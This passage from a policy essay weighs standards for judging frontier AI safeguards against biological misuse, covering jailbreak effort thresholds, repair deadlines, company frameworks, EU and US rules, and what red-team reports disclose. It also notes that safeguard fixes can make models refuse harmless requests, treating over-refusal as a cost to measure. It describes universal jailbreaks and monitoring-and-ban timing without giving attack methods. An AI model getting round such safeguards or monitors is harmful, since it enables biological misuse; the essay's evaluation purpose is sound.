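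A model can fail the standard without being dangerous. One that knows little biology, for example, could fail the biological part without giving an attacker much help, so a government using the standard would also need capability tests.

A release standard could also require a minimum amount of attacker effort, such as an average of 200 expert hours to find a universal jailbreak. AISI wants thresholds of this general kind, matched to levels of risk, so that developers can make release decisions transparently. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends stricter requirements for models that give more biological uplift, even within a single capability tier.

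An effort threshold fits directly into the calculation of harm, but checking it takes a lot of time. Under the usual assumptions, testers would have to search for about 600 hours without success to show with 95 percent confidence that a successful attack takes more than 200 hours on average. Because a published jailbreak would void the result, the threshold would also need a deadline for repairs.

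The strictest approach is to act on any demonstrated bypass, as US officials did with Fable 5. Regulators then don't have to argue about severity with a company that grades its own product. But if every leading model has some bypass, as Anthropic argues, applying this rule to every model would halt new releases and punish companies that look hard for weaknesses.

A milder rule would leave the model on sale while the developer repairs the bypass. But a repair can also block harmless requests, as Fable 5's did, so if the rule applied to every minor finding, dozens of repairs could make a model much less useful.

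A regulator could combine these approaches by using the Minimal Standard to reject weak systems with little testing, requiring a certain level of effort for the rest, and setting repair deadlines based on how serious a bypass is. Anthropic's standard would fit this scheme if it specified how long testers must search before "none found" counts, and how quickly monitoring must stop an attack.

### What OpenAI and Google say they require

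Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also do this during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews a Safeguards Report before making a recommendation.

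*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The criticism is fair, because two people could read the same red-team results and disagree about whether OpenAI had met its own standard.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, is somewhat more specific. The severe harms it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI must document why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could make that justification fail. Those conditions resemble the withdrawal condition in the example safety case, but the framework doesn't quantify acceptable risk or set a deadline for closing a jailbreak.

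In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the criteria in its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, it said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity.

The August post also shows that a developer can commit to a response time. When OpenAI's internal monitoring raises its highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule covers how models behave during training and other internal work. A similar rule for jailbreaks by customers would supply part of the exposure calculation.

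Google DeepMind says in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that it aims to justify releases with safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". That phrase is no more precise than OpenAI's wording, but a published safety case would let outsiders see how the company had interpreted it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers risk assessment, security measures and incident reporting. The Act's original timetable allowed the European Commission to fine these developers from 2 August 2026.

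Companies that sign the code agree to keep assessing risks before and after release. They accept that they will often need measures that are at least state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk. This could give FAR.AI's results some legal weight. If two companies' safeguards stop a set of simple attacks and a third company's don't, the third will find it hard to argue that its measures are state of the art.

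California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both SB 53 and the EU code.

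Neither the EU code nor SB 53 sets a minimum number of hours of attack that safeguards must withstand, and both rely heavily on documents that companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 such documents against 65 criteria and noted that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies accountable. This may discourage companies from making precise commitments, such as closing every universal jailbreak within five days, because it would be clear when they had broken them. A company that promises only to minimise risk "sufficiently" can nearly always argue that it has done so.

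The federal framework in the United States is formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The export controls on Fable 5 came ten days after the order.

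Anthropic has promised to give government partners early access to its models and safeguards, and to support the testing with staff and computing power. The government's testing body, CAISI, has already examined Fable 5's safeguards. A team of four would have about 670 working hours in thirty days, just enough to check the 200-hour threshold above if it began searching immediately.

The public doesn't know what test result, if any, would lead the government to oppose a release. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials wouldn't provide details. Developers may know more, but customers and outside researchers can't tell what it means for a model to have gone through the government's testing process.

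### What a test report must disclose

A government or company can apply its chosen standard only if test reports contain enough detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard for capability tests in chemistry and biology. For safeguards, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly proposes that developers report results for each category of biological risk, the share of harmless prompts refused, and separate findings for each major product that uses the model.

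The table below lists what a reader needs to use a safeguard test in a safety case, and compares that list with the leaderboard report by Timm and colleagues, one of the most detailed so far.

| What a report must disclose | What Timm and colleagues disclose | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and date | Seven versions, the weeks of testing, reasoning levels and limits on answer length | Yes |
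| Threat model | An attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and uses fixed attacks through the developer's programming interface | Mostly |
| Testers' skill and effort | 1,500 combinations, 500 of them chosen by one experienced tester, but no hours for that person | Partly |
| Requests and criterion of success | How the team wrote and reviewed 360 requests, and the 75 percent threshold | Yes |
| Grader's mistakes | Error rates by subject and by model, checked against people | Yes for weaker models |
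| Evidence that the test can find weaknesses | Hundreds of successes on Grok and Gemini | Yes |
| Answers obtained by any combination of techniques | Average success rates and counts of universal jailbreaks | Partly |
| Harmless requests refused | No test | No |
| Flags, bans and time to repair | No figures | No |
| Arrangements for review and retesting | Developers saw the full version before publication, and FAR.AI plans updates for major new models | Mostly |

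Reporting the test settings lets readers judge whether a comparison between models was fair, and shows them which runs to repeat if they doubt it. Timm and colleagues first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning, but tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning. They say that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. If so, the lower setting put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, and can't explain why they did better.

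They also explain why they publish only part of what they know about the successful jailbreaks. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version. This keeps working attacks away from the public while letting qualified people check the findings. Developers could do the same with their own test reports.

Despite these gaps, the report is good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell below FAR.AI's floor, because a working jailbreak is enough to show that. It can't show whether Fable 5's safeguards block too many harmless requests to be worthwhile, since it has no results for such requests. It also doesn't show how far an attacker running the same tests would have got before losing an account. Developers could find that out after a test like this. Anthropic, for example, could use its stored records to count the queries its systems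 flagged and work out when it would have banned an ordinary customer.
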